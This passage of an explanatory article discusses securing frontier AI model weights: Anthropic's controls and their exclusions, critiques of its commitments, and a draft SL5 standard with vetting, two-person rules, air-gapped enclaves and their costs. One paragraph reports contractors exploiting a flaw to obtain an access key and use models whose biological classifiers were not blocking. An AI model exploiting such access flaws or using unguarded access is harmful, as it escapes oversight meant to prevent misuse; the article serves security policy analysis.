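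Anthropic found that setting the limits also had a more immediate benefit. Its staff had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which made them better at detecting and responding to attacks. A company with no large file to protect could benefit from the same exercise.

Anthropic designed these controls for criminals, corporate spies and less sophisticated insiders. It excluded attacks by states that specifically target the company, and it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who include anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore didn't claim that the controls would protect against the employees who use the two-party system, although a second approval makes it harder for one of them to steal weights.

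Some critics doubted that the company met even this lower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the promise to resist corporate espionage teams covers teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That promise is hard to keep if a company rents computers from some of those firms.

Outsiders have trouble checking how far Anthropic has come since then. Anthropic removed details from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. This is sensible, but the 2025 descriptions may now be out of date.

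Protecting the weights also doesn't prevent people from misusing a model without stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. During that access, the model's biological classifiers were not set to block anything. Nobody took any weights. An air gap would have kept the contractors out of a model used only inside the laboratory, but a company can't put an air gap around a model it sells online.

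### Vetting, distributed training and slower research

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that much remains unsolved. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents. They propose a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and people in the most sensitive positions would also go through interviews and a new check every 13 months. But a company can use only sources it can lawfully access. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring, and the Task Force hasn't settled how to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard.

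The two-person rules partly make up for weak vetting, because a spy would need a second person's help or inattention. But a state that can place one spy in a laboratory may be able to place two. Thiergart and colleagues say laboratories may eventually need the government's help, for example through classified contracts or new legal powers.

They also ask whether a laboratory can meaningfully certify its own buildings, as the draft allows. The company's security chief would decide whether the Red Zones met the standard, and every month of delay would cost the company money.

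The rules would make training across several sites especially difficult. Copies of a model at different sites have to exchange what they learn, often in updates about as large as the model itself, and in ordinary training they may do this every few seconds. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites can't connect directly, and sending one two-terabyte update at the illustrative limit would take six months.

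Couriers could carry encrypted drives between the enclaves instead. One two-terabyte drive a day moves as much data as a continuous connection of 185 megabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily exchanges by drive might work for reinforcement learning, but warn that distributed training may be infeasible. They are also unsure whether even two encryption devices can protect a long-distance line against a capable state. If they can't, the rule would be hard to relax.

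Research inside the enclaves would be slower too. Researchers who study how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour need direct access to the weights, and some of them are looking for signs of the misalignment that the draft doesn't yet address. They often change a program slightly, check the result and change it again. If testing and signing each version took an hour, a researcher could try only a few in an afternoon. A laboratory could reduce the delay by approving flexible research tools in advance, but the more those tools can do, the harder it is to confirm that nobody can combine them to leak the weights.

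The draft gives no estimate of the total cost. Keeping two people in one Red Zone around the clock takes 336 person-hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff. For comparison, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles in May 2025, under a standard that excluded the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. The Task Force may now be able to measure some of the costs, because its team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI laboratories, according to MATS's *Guy*, a research programme's profile of one of the draft's authors.

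In August, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposed 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, meant for laboratories to introduce within six to 12 months. A laboratory could start with these while it plans the buildings and orders the chips for SL5, but it would remain exposed to the most capable states in the meantime.
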